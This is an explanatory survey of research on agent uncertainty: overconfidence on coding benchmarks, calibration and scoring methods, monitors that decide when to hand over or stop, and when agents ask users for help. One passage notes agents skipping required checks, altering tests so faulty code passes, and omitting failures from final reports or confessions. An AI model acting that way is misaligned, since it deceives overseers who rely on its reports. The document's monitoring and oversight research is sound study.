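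Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences can instead overestimate its chance of success, because small overstatements compound. Even if the steps are independent, an agent that claims 95% confidence at each of ten steps and is right 90% of the time gets a product of 60%, but its true chance of success is about 35%. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and compared its confidence with the results. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16 to 20 points for single questions and 36 to 53 points for the products. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at the individual steps mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

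Multiplying also assumes that a task succeeds exactly when every step does. But an agent can recover by retrying a failed command, or fail because its commands all run perfectly but do the wrong thing. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that one failed step often does ruin a run, but it also considers using the last, average or lowest confidence instead of the product. For steps at 90%, 90%, 30% and 90%, these give 90%, 75% and 30%, while the product is 22%. Which estimate is right depends on whether the agent repaired the doubtful step, and the four numbers don't show that.

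### Asking before, during and after the work

The alternative is to ask directly for the probability of overall success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it, so it could not check the answer with tests.

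The estimating agent made its estimates under four conditions. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the partial run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes) and estimated whether the patch was correct. The fourth condition was the same review with a prompt to look for bugs before giving a number.

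The table shows the average predicted success, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average prediction is too high. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%. A developer who accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would accept most of the failed ones.

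#### Why reviewing the finished work did not help

Seeing the patch did not visibly help the reviewer predict success, although it provides strictly more information than the task alone. For all three models, the ordinary review was slightly worse at ranking successes above failures than the estimate made beforehand. The differences are too small to be sure of, since there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

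Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as finding the exact name of a setting in another program without a reference. After the work, the reviewing agent called the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

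A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Estimates made while the work was in progress were not much better. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A rule that stopped Claude's runs when confidence dropped sharply would have stopped nearly all of them. Only Gemini got better at ranking its runs by their chance of success, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

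#### What the bug-finding prompt changed

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the methods tried with each model. One patch in a library catalogue added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the field further, found that another function would still leave it out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. That patch also failed. The bug-finding prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

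Lower estimates are not necessarily better informed, though, since subtracting the same amount from every estimate would improve calibration without changing the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this by comparing how much the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drops were nearly uniform, at 11 and 12 points. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates, fitted to known outcomes, had a calibration error of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad patches may reflect real detection of bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant.

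The prompt also reduced false agreement between models. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. A developer who relied on agreement between models would usually have been wrong in both cases.

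#### How much do broken tasks matter?

These findings depend on how accurately the benchmark identifies working patches. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If broken tasks reject acceptable patches, the models succeed more often than their scores show, and some of their apparent overconfidence is due to errors in the benchmark.

As a rough calculation, suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and rejected every patch. GPT-5.2-Codex then solved 35 of the 70 sound tasks, or 50%, Claude 39% and Gemini 31%. If their average predictions were the same on the sound tasks as on the whole set, they were still 23, 22 and 46 points too high. If, at the extreme, every patch for a broken task was in fact correct, the true success rates would be 65%, 57% and 52%, and the gaps would shrink to 8, 4 and 25 points. But that would require the models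 to get every broken task right while failing at least half of the sound ones.

Correcting for the broken tasks changes the size of the overconfidence more than it changes the poor ranking. Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex did as well on the broken tasks as on the sound ones, so that 15 of its 65 recorded failures were really successes. If the broken tasks were spread evenly over its estimates, the AUROC for the ordinary review would rise only from 0.58 to about 0.60. The broken tasks make the overconfidence figure of 73% against 35% unreliable, but they give little reason to think that the models could tell their good patches from their bad ones.

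### Confidence during a run

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, instead of a separate reviewer, for the probability that it would eventually succeed. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent gave an estimate after every call. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent got to know the task.

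All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so during the run. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their estimates first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which made them better at ranking those tasks above the ones they would fail. Their estimates then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, which pushed the AUROC below its starting value. Several of the Sonnet models recovered when the prompt asked them to reflect on the submitted answer. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at ranking during the run. Models that reason before they act did no better than the others.

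These results seem to contradict Kaddour and colleagues, who saw Claude's confidence fall sharply during the work. But the two studies used different Claude models and tasks, and one asked the agent doing the work while the other asked a separate agent. A separate agent looking at a half-finished repair sees that it is incomplete, while the agent doing the work may count each completed action as progress. Neither the rises nor the falls in confidence closely matched the outcomes, so a developer can't treat either as a sign of success or failure without first testing that particular set-up.

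#### From too much doubt to too little

Lin and colleagues measured how the error changes from one step to the next. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, was given 300 questions that need facts from several documents, and it answered 65.7% of them correctly. It could search up to six times or stop and answer, and at each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

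At step 1, the average estimate was 17 percentage points below the actual success rate (−0.17). The estimate rose relative to the success rate at every step, and by step 6 it was 32 points too high (+0.32). The overall calibration error was 0.125, smaller than the error at either step, because averaging over the whole run largely cancels the early underestimates against the later overestimates.

The figures imply that the agent's average estimate hardly moved, from about 49% at step 1 to 45% at step 6. But the group of runs still going changed. Easy questions were finished in three steps, and only two of the 15 runs (13%) that reached step 6 succeeded. Needing six steps was a strong sign that a run would fail, but the agent's estimates barely reflected this.

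Those 15 runs are also the main weakness of the result. Two thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so the results for later steps rest on very few cases, all from one ageing model on short tasks. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions. It answered more of them correctly (71.7%), but its estimates were less accurate and too high at every step. They were too high by 25 points early in the run and by 61 points late in it, although the late figure comes from only 13 estimates. Unlike the first model, Gemini was not underconfident early on, but its overconfidence also grew during the run.

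It appeared in long runs too. In ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Gap over steps 1–10 | Gap over steps 41–50 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 points | +42 points | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 points | +83 points | 0.293 | 0.768 |

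The last column is from a simple formula that predicts success using only the number of steps taken so far. It was much better than either model's stated confidence. Llama's confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293, which means that it tended to be higher in the runs that failed. On the short question-answering tasks, the step count was a weak predictor, and Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better. Anyone who wants to use an agent's own estimates should first check whether they predict success better than the step count does.

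The models also gave a confidence estimate for each action. On average, these estimates were too low, even late in the run, when the models' estimates for the whole task were far too high. A developer therefore cannot infer one error from the other.

The average also hides how confident the agents were in their first mistakes. The first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both models were about 85% confident in it. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been relative to the goal, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded after a first error. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on recovery, which left too few to finish the task.

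### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

An agent's estimate of its chances also affects what it attempts. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine contracts, one after another, each to write a short program. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it did not, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

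At these stakes, a model that aims only to maximize expected profit should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. This is Chow's rule from earlier, with declining in place of abstaining. If the model estimates its chance at 80%, the estimated profit from accepting is $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. If the real chance is 40%, accepting loses $0.20 on average, even though the model applied the rule correctly to its estimate.

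Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility, given the probabilities they stated and some aversion to risk. The models still did badly because they overestimated their chances of success. Telling an agent to be careful, or increasing the penalty for failure, therefore targets how it acts on its estimates, which already works, rather than the estimates themselves.

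Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of record but hardly changed its estimates and kept earning about nothing. Sonnet improved almost entirely by accepting fewer contracts, and it got no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Even after failing half of the time, every model still predicted success more than half of the time. The experiment did not allow hidden reasoning, because models could have used it to solve the task before estimating their chances, so reasoning models might do better in practice.

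### Scoring the estimates

Correcting an agent's estimates to match recorded outcomes can make them look well calibrated but leave them useless. Lin and colleagues applied a standard correction to Llama's estimates in ALFWorld, which reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to almost zero by giving nearly every point in every run the same estimate, about 11%. That is the success rate averaged over steps rather than runs. It is below the 32% of tasks completed because failed runs were longer and so count for more. The corrected estimates had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance at identifying the runs that would fail. With Qwen2.5-32B, using one correction for the whole run removed most of the early error but left the overconfidence at the end.

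In Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the argument is that such measures reward the wrong thing. Calibration error and AUROC each capture only one of the two properties that an estimate needs. Combining a run's estimates into one number first, whether the last or the lowest, discards the rest of them. The authors propose to score every estimate in the run against the final outcome with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. With the Brier score introduced earlier, the penalty for a run is

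Σ *w*ₜ(*F*ₜ − *Y*)²,

where *F*ₜ is the estimate at step *t*, *Y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. Their default weights are largest for the early steps, where a bad estimate can still affect what the agent does next.

If two agents each fail a three-step run, the first might estimate its chance of success at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the second at 30%, 25% and 20%. A score based only on the last estimate treats them as equal. Weighting the squared errors by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives the second agent a lower penalty, 0.07 against 0.45, because it gave a useful warning from the start. Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent minimises its expected penalty only by reporting its true chance of success at every step.

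The rule needs an outcome for every run, but agents often hit a time or step limit before they finish. Counting those runs as failures is simple but pessimistic. Raghu and colleagues found that including them can change which method looks best. The same caution applies to Lin and colleagues' measurements, since many of their late estimates come from runs that were about to hit the limit.

### Learning from the whole trajectory

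Holistic Trajectory Calibration tries to get a better estimate without relying on what the agent says. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) train a small separate model on finished runs with known outcomes. In their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, they compare the method to checking a student's work instead of grading only the result.

The method calculates 48 features of a run from the probabilities that the agent's language model gave to each token it wrote. These features describe how confidence changed from step to step, how erratic it was within a step, the state of the first and last steps, and the length of the run and its steps. A logistic regression then predicts success by adding up the features with fixed weights and turning the total into a probability. The method uses such a simple model because labelled runs are expensive to collect. With 100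 to 400 of them, the regression beat neural networks trained on the same task.

The table compares a version that selects the most useful features with the confidence that the agent stated:

| Test | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.655 | 0.752 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.593 | 0.706 | 0.454 | 0.102 |
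| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.031 |

The gains in ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA are substantial. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is the most impressive in calibration but the least useful, because when an agent fails most of the questions, giving every run a low probability can produce good calibration. Measured by AUROC, the trained model separated successes from failures there only slightly better than the agent had.

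No single feature mattered everywhere, but the state of the first or last step was most often the best predictor. This partly explains why the method transfers unevenly. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained on HotpotQA itself. Its AUROC on GPQA was 0.629, compared with 0.706 for a calibrator trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro had a calibration error of about 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as high as the error of the agent's own confidence.

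Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, whose tasks require an assistant to plan and use tools. Its calibration error was lower than that of a version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but so was its AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). The general version therefore gave better probabilities on average but was worse at choosing which runs to check. GAIA is the only one of the eight tests that resembles the open-ended work people give to agents, and the method got its weakest results there and on the hardest exam. The method also can't be used with a provider that hides token probabilities.

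#### An independent test, and a look inside

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested the method on interactive coding tasks of at most ten turns each: Linux shell commands, database queries and small Python functions. The tests used three open coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 across the nine combinations of model and task, and was higher than that of the average token probability in all nine.

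A probe of the kind described earlier had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations, from 0.704 to 0.842. In the ninth, a method that tracks how far the model's activations move between steps did best. The probe averages the activations at the end of each action over the run and predicts success from that average. It needs no extra answers or prompts, because the model computes the activations anyway.

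However, Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same type of task, and the results in the previous section suggest that probes lose much of their advantage on other types. The models were also small, and the tasks lasted only a few turns. A run of several hours can go wrong at more points, and there are far fewer labelled examples of such runs.

### Knowing and telling

An agent can leave a likely failure unreported because it has no usable sign of it, or because it has one and reports something else. An agent that can't tell a good patch from a bad one needs better evidence, such as tests it can run. If it already has that evidence, it needs an incentive to report it accurately.

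The trained calibrators show that a run can contain signs of failure that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. They don't show that the model could have reported those signs, because the calibrators learned to recognize them from runs with known outcomes. Barkan and colleagues found that the probabilities the models stated strongly predicted which contracts they then accepted. In these experiments, the models seem to have acted on the same mistaken estimates that they reported.

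Agents also fall short in ways that a probability of success doesn't cover. An agent may skip a check it was told to make, or change a test so that faulty code passes. These failures appear in the trajectory, and often in the model's own reasoning, but the final message may omit them because graders tend to prefer messages that report success.

OpenAI's work on "confessions" (2025) addresses this second kind of silence. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on where it fell short of its instructions. Training rewards that report only for honesty, so admitting a shortfall doesn't lower the reward for the answer. The user gets a statement about what the agent did, which is often easier to act on than a number. A reviewer who reads "I did not run the tests" knows to run them.

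A confession can include only the shortfalls that the model recognises. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment rated failed patches highly, so they would honestly have reported that the work was fine. A model with a reason to hide a failure could also leave it out of the confession, which would defeat the method.

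## When should an agent stop and ask for help?

An agent should ask for help when the answer could improve the outcome. A high risk of failure isn't enough reason to ask, because two runs can be equally likely to fail when one needs only a quick answer from the user and the other has already erased the data it depends on. Asking rescues the first run but wastes the user's time on the second. A rule that the agent asks whenever its estimated chance of failure passes, say, 50% would therefore be wrong even with perfect estimates, and agents' own estimates are too inflated to make it work well.

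### What stepping in is worth

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the decision should depend on the intervention advantage, which is how much better the outcome is expected to be if someone steps in than if the agent carries on. For an intervention *i* at a point *h* in the run, it is

*A*ᵢ(*h*) = E[*U* | *i*, *h*] − E[*U* | carry on, *h*],

where *U* is the value of the final outcome minus the costs along the way. An intervention can be a question to the user, a handover to a person or a larger model, an undone step, or simply stopping. The agent should take the one with the largest advantage, and carry on if none has a positive one.

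Suppose a finished task is worth 100, a wrong result costs 50, stopping is worth 0, and a question costs 5 because it interrupts the user. An agent has three runs in progress:

| Run | Success if it carries on | Success after asking | Value of carrying on | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a hard task, and the agent is unsure which of two files the user meant | 20% | 90% | −20 | 80 |
| B: the agent has erased its only copy of the data | 20% | 20% | −20 | −25 |
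| C: an easier task with the same doubt about the files | 70% | 90% | 55 | 80 |

Asking has an advantage of 100 in run A, −5 in run B and 25 in run C. The best option in run B is to stop. An agent that asks when the risk of failure is above 50% asks in A and B and carries on in C, for a total value of 110, while the best choices would give 160. No threshold on risk reaches 160, because A and B have the same risk but need different actions.

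Chow's rule is the special case in which stopping is the only intervention and always has the same loss. If an error has a loss of 1, stopping has a loss of *d* and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, stopping reduces the expected loss by (1 − *p*) − *d*. This is positive exactly when *p* is below 1 − *d*, so the best rule is a threshold on risk. This no longer holds once the value of the alternative to continuing varies from run to run for reasons other than risk.

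Learning to defer already takes the helper's accuracy into account, but when an agent defers, the helper also inherits whatever the agent has done so far. An ordinary log records only what happened after the action the agent took, so it doesn't show how the run would have ended if a person had taken over at, say, step 12.

### What happens when the monitor predicts the wrong thing

Zhang and colleagues got the missing outcomes by replaying runs in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, with agents built on two small open models. They restored a run to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. The expert was ideal, so that weak help would not distort the comparison. They then trained monitors on the results and measured each monitor's regret, the value it lost by not choosing the best option, on a scale where quitting is worth 0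 and success about 1.

A monitor that stepped in when failure looked likely had a regret of 0.513. Regret fell to 0.094 when the researchers changed only what the monitor learned to predict, from whether the agent would fail to how well the run would go if the expert took over. The 26 inputs, the learning method and the way of setting thresholds stayed the same.

The risk score predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was the best option at 46% and quitting at 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups. Recalibration can't separate them either, because it changes the scores without changing their order. In one test, recalibration cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the regret.

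They also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the ideal expert. After every step, a monitor decided whether the small agent should continue, hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4, or quit.

| Rule | Runs handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over or quit according to the risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Choose by the expected outcome of each option | 35% | 45% |
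| Hand over every run | 100% | 40% |

The improvement is real but starts from a low base. A success scored 1 point and a failure lost 1, with small deductions for handovers and steps, and the better monitor beat quitting every task at the outset by only 0.03 points. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. On other tasks the gain was smaller. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on a set of simulated science experiments, and it barely changed on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was a second attempt by the same model.

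Collecting the training data roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, although a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the gain in a separate test. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs an environment that developers can rewind. They can rewind a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository, but they can't undo an email that a customer has already received.

#### Help that does harm

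Interrupting a run that was going well can ruin it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. It did this very well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read next.

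On HotPotQA, an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of questions correctly without the monitor and between 34% and 39% with it, depending on the version of the intervention. An agent built on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points. The monitor predicted failure almost as well for the MiniMax agent (0.90) as for the GLM agent (0.97), so prediction alone doesn't explain the difference. Vasudev and colleagues attribute it to how each agent handles being corrected partway through a task.

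Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without help, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is then

*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore 82%, and since 89% is higher, they predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The spoiling rate rests on very few runs, because so few succeeded to begin with, but the direction of the prediction was right.

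A developer can run the same trial before switching on any monitor. But the formula averages over all runs, so it shows whether a given kind of help is worth having without identifying which runs should get it. The help in this study was also weak, because the same model had to continue after a warning or an undone step. A monitor that calls in someone more capable should rescue more runs.

### Why an early flag can be worth more than an accurate one

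A flag is useful only while someone can still act on it. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which the agent can easily reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which it can't. Handing over tends to be most useful just before an irreversible step and less useful afterwards. Waiting can also be useful, because later steps may reveal whether the agent needs help at all. Mathematicians call this kind of timing problem optimal stopping.

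Suppose an agent tidies a shared folder, and in 30 of every 100 runs it is about to delete files that someone needs. Losing the files does 100 units of harm, and asking a question does 2. A check just before the deletion detects 20 of the 30 bad runs but also interrupts 20 good ones. A check at the end of the run, after the deletion, detects all 30 and interrupts no good ones.

| | Early check | Late check |
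|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 40 | 30 |
| Total cost if deletion is permanent | 1,080 | 3,060 |
| Total cost if a caught deletion can be undone for 5 | 1,080 | 210 |

Although the late check is perfect, it leads to nearly three times as much loss as the early one when the files can't be recovered. If the system keeps a backup, the late check is much better. Keeping backups can therefore do more for safety than improving the agent's uncertainty estimates, because it lets the system restore files after a late flag.

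Agents' confidence signals tend to arrive late. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model does the work, but a large one can take over single steps. At each step, the small model reasons and proposes an action, and the system computes the action's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its words were on average. If the perplexity is above a threshold, the large model reasons through the step from scratch and its action replaces the proposal, after which the small model resumes. The researchers used 100 practice runs to set the threshold so that the large model would step in about five times per run.

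They ran 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| System | Tasks completed | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68% | $9 |
| Large model takes over random steps | 77% | $14 |
| Large model takes over uncertain steps | 81% | $16 |
| Large model alone | 78% | $45 |

Deferring about 15% of the steps was enough to match the large model at roughly a third of its cost. Random takeovers produced 9 of the 13 points gained, so most of the gain did not depend on the uncertainty signal. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the sampling error, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferring on uncertainty beat deferring at random with every pair of models they tried. The result also depends on the task. In MiniGrid, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the same pair completed 95% of the tasks and GPT-5.2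 alone completed 99%.

On ALFWorld, takeovers were concentrated towards the end of the runs. The small model became more uncertain as it went further wrong, so the large model often took over too late to prevent the damage. In MiniGrid, many takeovers came early, when the agent had started from an awkward position. Piatrashyn and colleagues used action perplexity because it identified wrong steps better than reasoning perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.62. Neither measure is accurate enough to rely on for steps that the agent can't undo.

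### A question for the user, or a fact the model lacks

An agent may be unsure because an instruction is unclear or because it lacks a fact. Suppose a user writes "send the report to Anna" and there are two Annas in the address book. Only the user knows which Anna they meant. If the agent instead doesn't know the legal deadline for filing the report, a search or a lawyer might help, but the user may not know either, and asking them would then annoy them without resolving the doubt. Clarification asks the user for information they have and leaves the agent in charge, while deferral passes the decision to someone better placed to make it.

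An agent can't tell from a single confidence score which of these to do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that has the agent separately rate, at every step, how much the request leaves open and how confident it is in its chosen action. The first rating runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. If that rating reaches a threshold, the agent must ask the user. The model states both ratings itself, so they have the weaknesses of stated confidence.

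#### Which question to ask

Deng and colleagues (2026), whose rule Lin and colleagues set out, choose the question with the highest expected information gain. Let θ be what the user wants, *q* a possible question and *a* the answer. The gain is

H(θ) − E[H(θ | *q*, *a*)],

the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the user's wishes now, minus the entropy it expects to be left with after the answer. The agent asks the best question only if the gain is greater than the cost of asking.

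Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the customer list". The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants duplicates merged, a 25% chance that she wants inactive customers deleted, and a 25% chance that she wants the formatting fixed. The entropy of these possibilities is 1.5 bits. Asking whether she wants inactive customers deleted would gain the agent 0.81 bits on average, and asking whether she wants duplicates merged would gain it 1 bit. Asking which of the three she wants would gain it all 1.5 bits, and she can answer just as quickly.

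However, bits don't measure consequences. If the agent is 95% sure that she wants the inactive customers deleted, asking her gains only 0.29 bits, but it prevents a permanent loss in one case in twenty. The agent therefore has to weigh the answer by what it would change, as the intervention advantage does.

Questions also burden users beyond the seconds it takes to reply. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends measuring interruptions per hour, question turns, rejected or ignored questions, and the time users need to resume what they were doing.

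### Coding agents that ask or assume

Programmers often give coding agents incomplete instructions, and an agent can either ask what they meant or guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to vague requests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the vagueness. Stating an assumption doesn't interrupt the user, and she can correct it when she reads the result. This suits work that is easy to redo, such as a draft or a small program, but it is a poor substitute for asking before the agent sends or deletes something.

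*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses a coding agent's uncertainty to decide when it should ask a question. Agents seem to be weak at noticing that information is missing, which they must do before they can ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested agents on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. When they did interact with the user, they got the information they needed and performed up to 74% better than they did without interaction.

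Tests of when agents ask for help need to include clear instructions as well as vague ones, since an agent that always asks would otherwise get a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, measures both. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 84.0% of all instructions. Other methods that asked about as often differed substantially in how often they decided correctly. *ClarEval* (2026) tests coding agents on clear problems from which part of the specification has been removed, such as the logic of the algorithm, so that the researchers know what information a good question would have recovered.

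Training an agent to make these decisions can make its uncertainty less useful for catching errors. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that choose between answering, using a tool, asking the user and admitting that they can't help. Rewarding correct choices raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 69% to 72%. But the share of its wrong choices that it made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, so an uncertainty threshold would miss more of its errors.

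The proposed remedy adds a reward for being more uncertain about wrong choices than right ones. Agents trained with this reward reached 81% accuracy and answered directly when they should have done something else 5% of the time, compared with 25% after ordinary training. However, they made unsupported tool calls more often (18% against 6%), so the reward changed the kinds of mistakes as well as the number.

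### Robots that ask and robots that don't

The best-known early system of this kind is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Robots that Ask for Help*. A language model proposes possible next actions for a robot, and conformal prediction narrows them to those that are plausible enough. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might be left with two actions, picking up a plastic bowl or picking up a metal one, and would have to ask which to do.

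KnowNo asks for help when the options are unclear, which suits ambiguous instructions. Piatrashyn and colleagues object that it has to score every possible action with a language model, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, and can pass a decision only to a person. Guarantees made separately for each step also weaken over long tasks. If the right action has up to a 5% chance of being missed at each step, then by Lin and colleagues' reasoning the chance of at least one miss over ten steps could be as high as 50%, unless the developer models how the steps depend on each other.

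Robots without such a mechanism tend to go ahead. Yeke and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of situations in which a robot should decline because of what it can't see or physical facts it can't be sure of, and found that agents proceed anyway, which they call a yes-man pattern. Lin and colleagues point out that the model may still have a signal of its uncertainty, but the part of the system that chooses actions may not use it.

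### How often agents ask in practice

The largest body of evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. The comparison of Claude Code's clarification requests with user interruptions covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to the figure captions that MarketNews reproduced. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company. Both rates rose with task complexity, but clarification requests rose faster.

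New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to a summary from CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. As users gained experience, interruptions also rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Experienced users seem to stop checking every action in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong.

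The 16.4% probably doesn't mean that the agent knows when a task is beyond its ability. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% gathered diagnostic information and 13% clarified a vague request. Most of these concern the user's preferences or missing information, so they don't show that Claude Code stops before the mistakes it would make confidently.

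In the same breakdown, 32% of users' interruptions supplied technical context that the agent was missing and hadn't asked for, at least not yet. The figures count only questions and interruptions that happened, so they don't show how often a question was needed but neither side raised it. They also come from the company that makes the product, and they cover only people who had chosen to use it.

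### Limits set in advance

A developer can decide beforehand which kinds of action always need permission, rather than relying on the agent's doubt. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating. The system sorts actions into tiers by how much harm they could do, and it withholds the riskiest ones or requires a person's approval for them, however confident the agent is. A purchase, a deletion or a message to an outsider would need approval every time, while reading a document would not.

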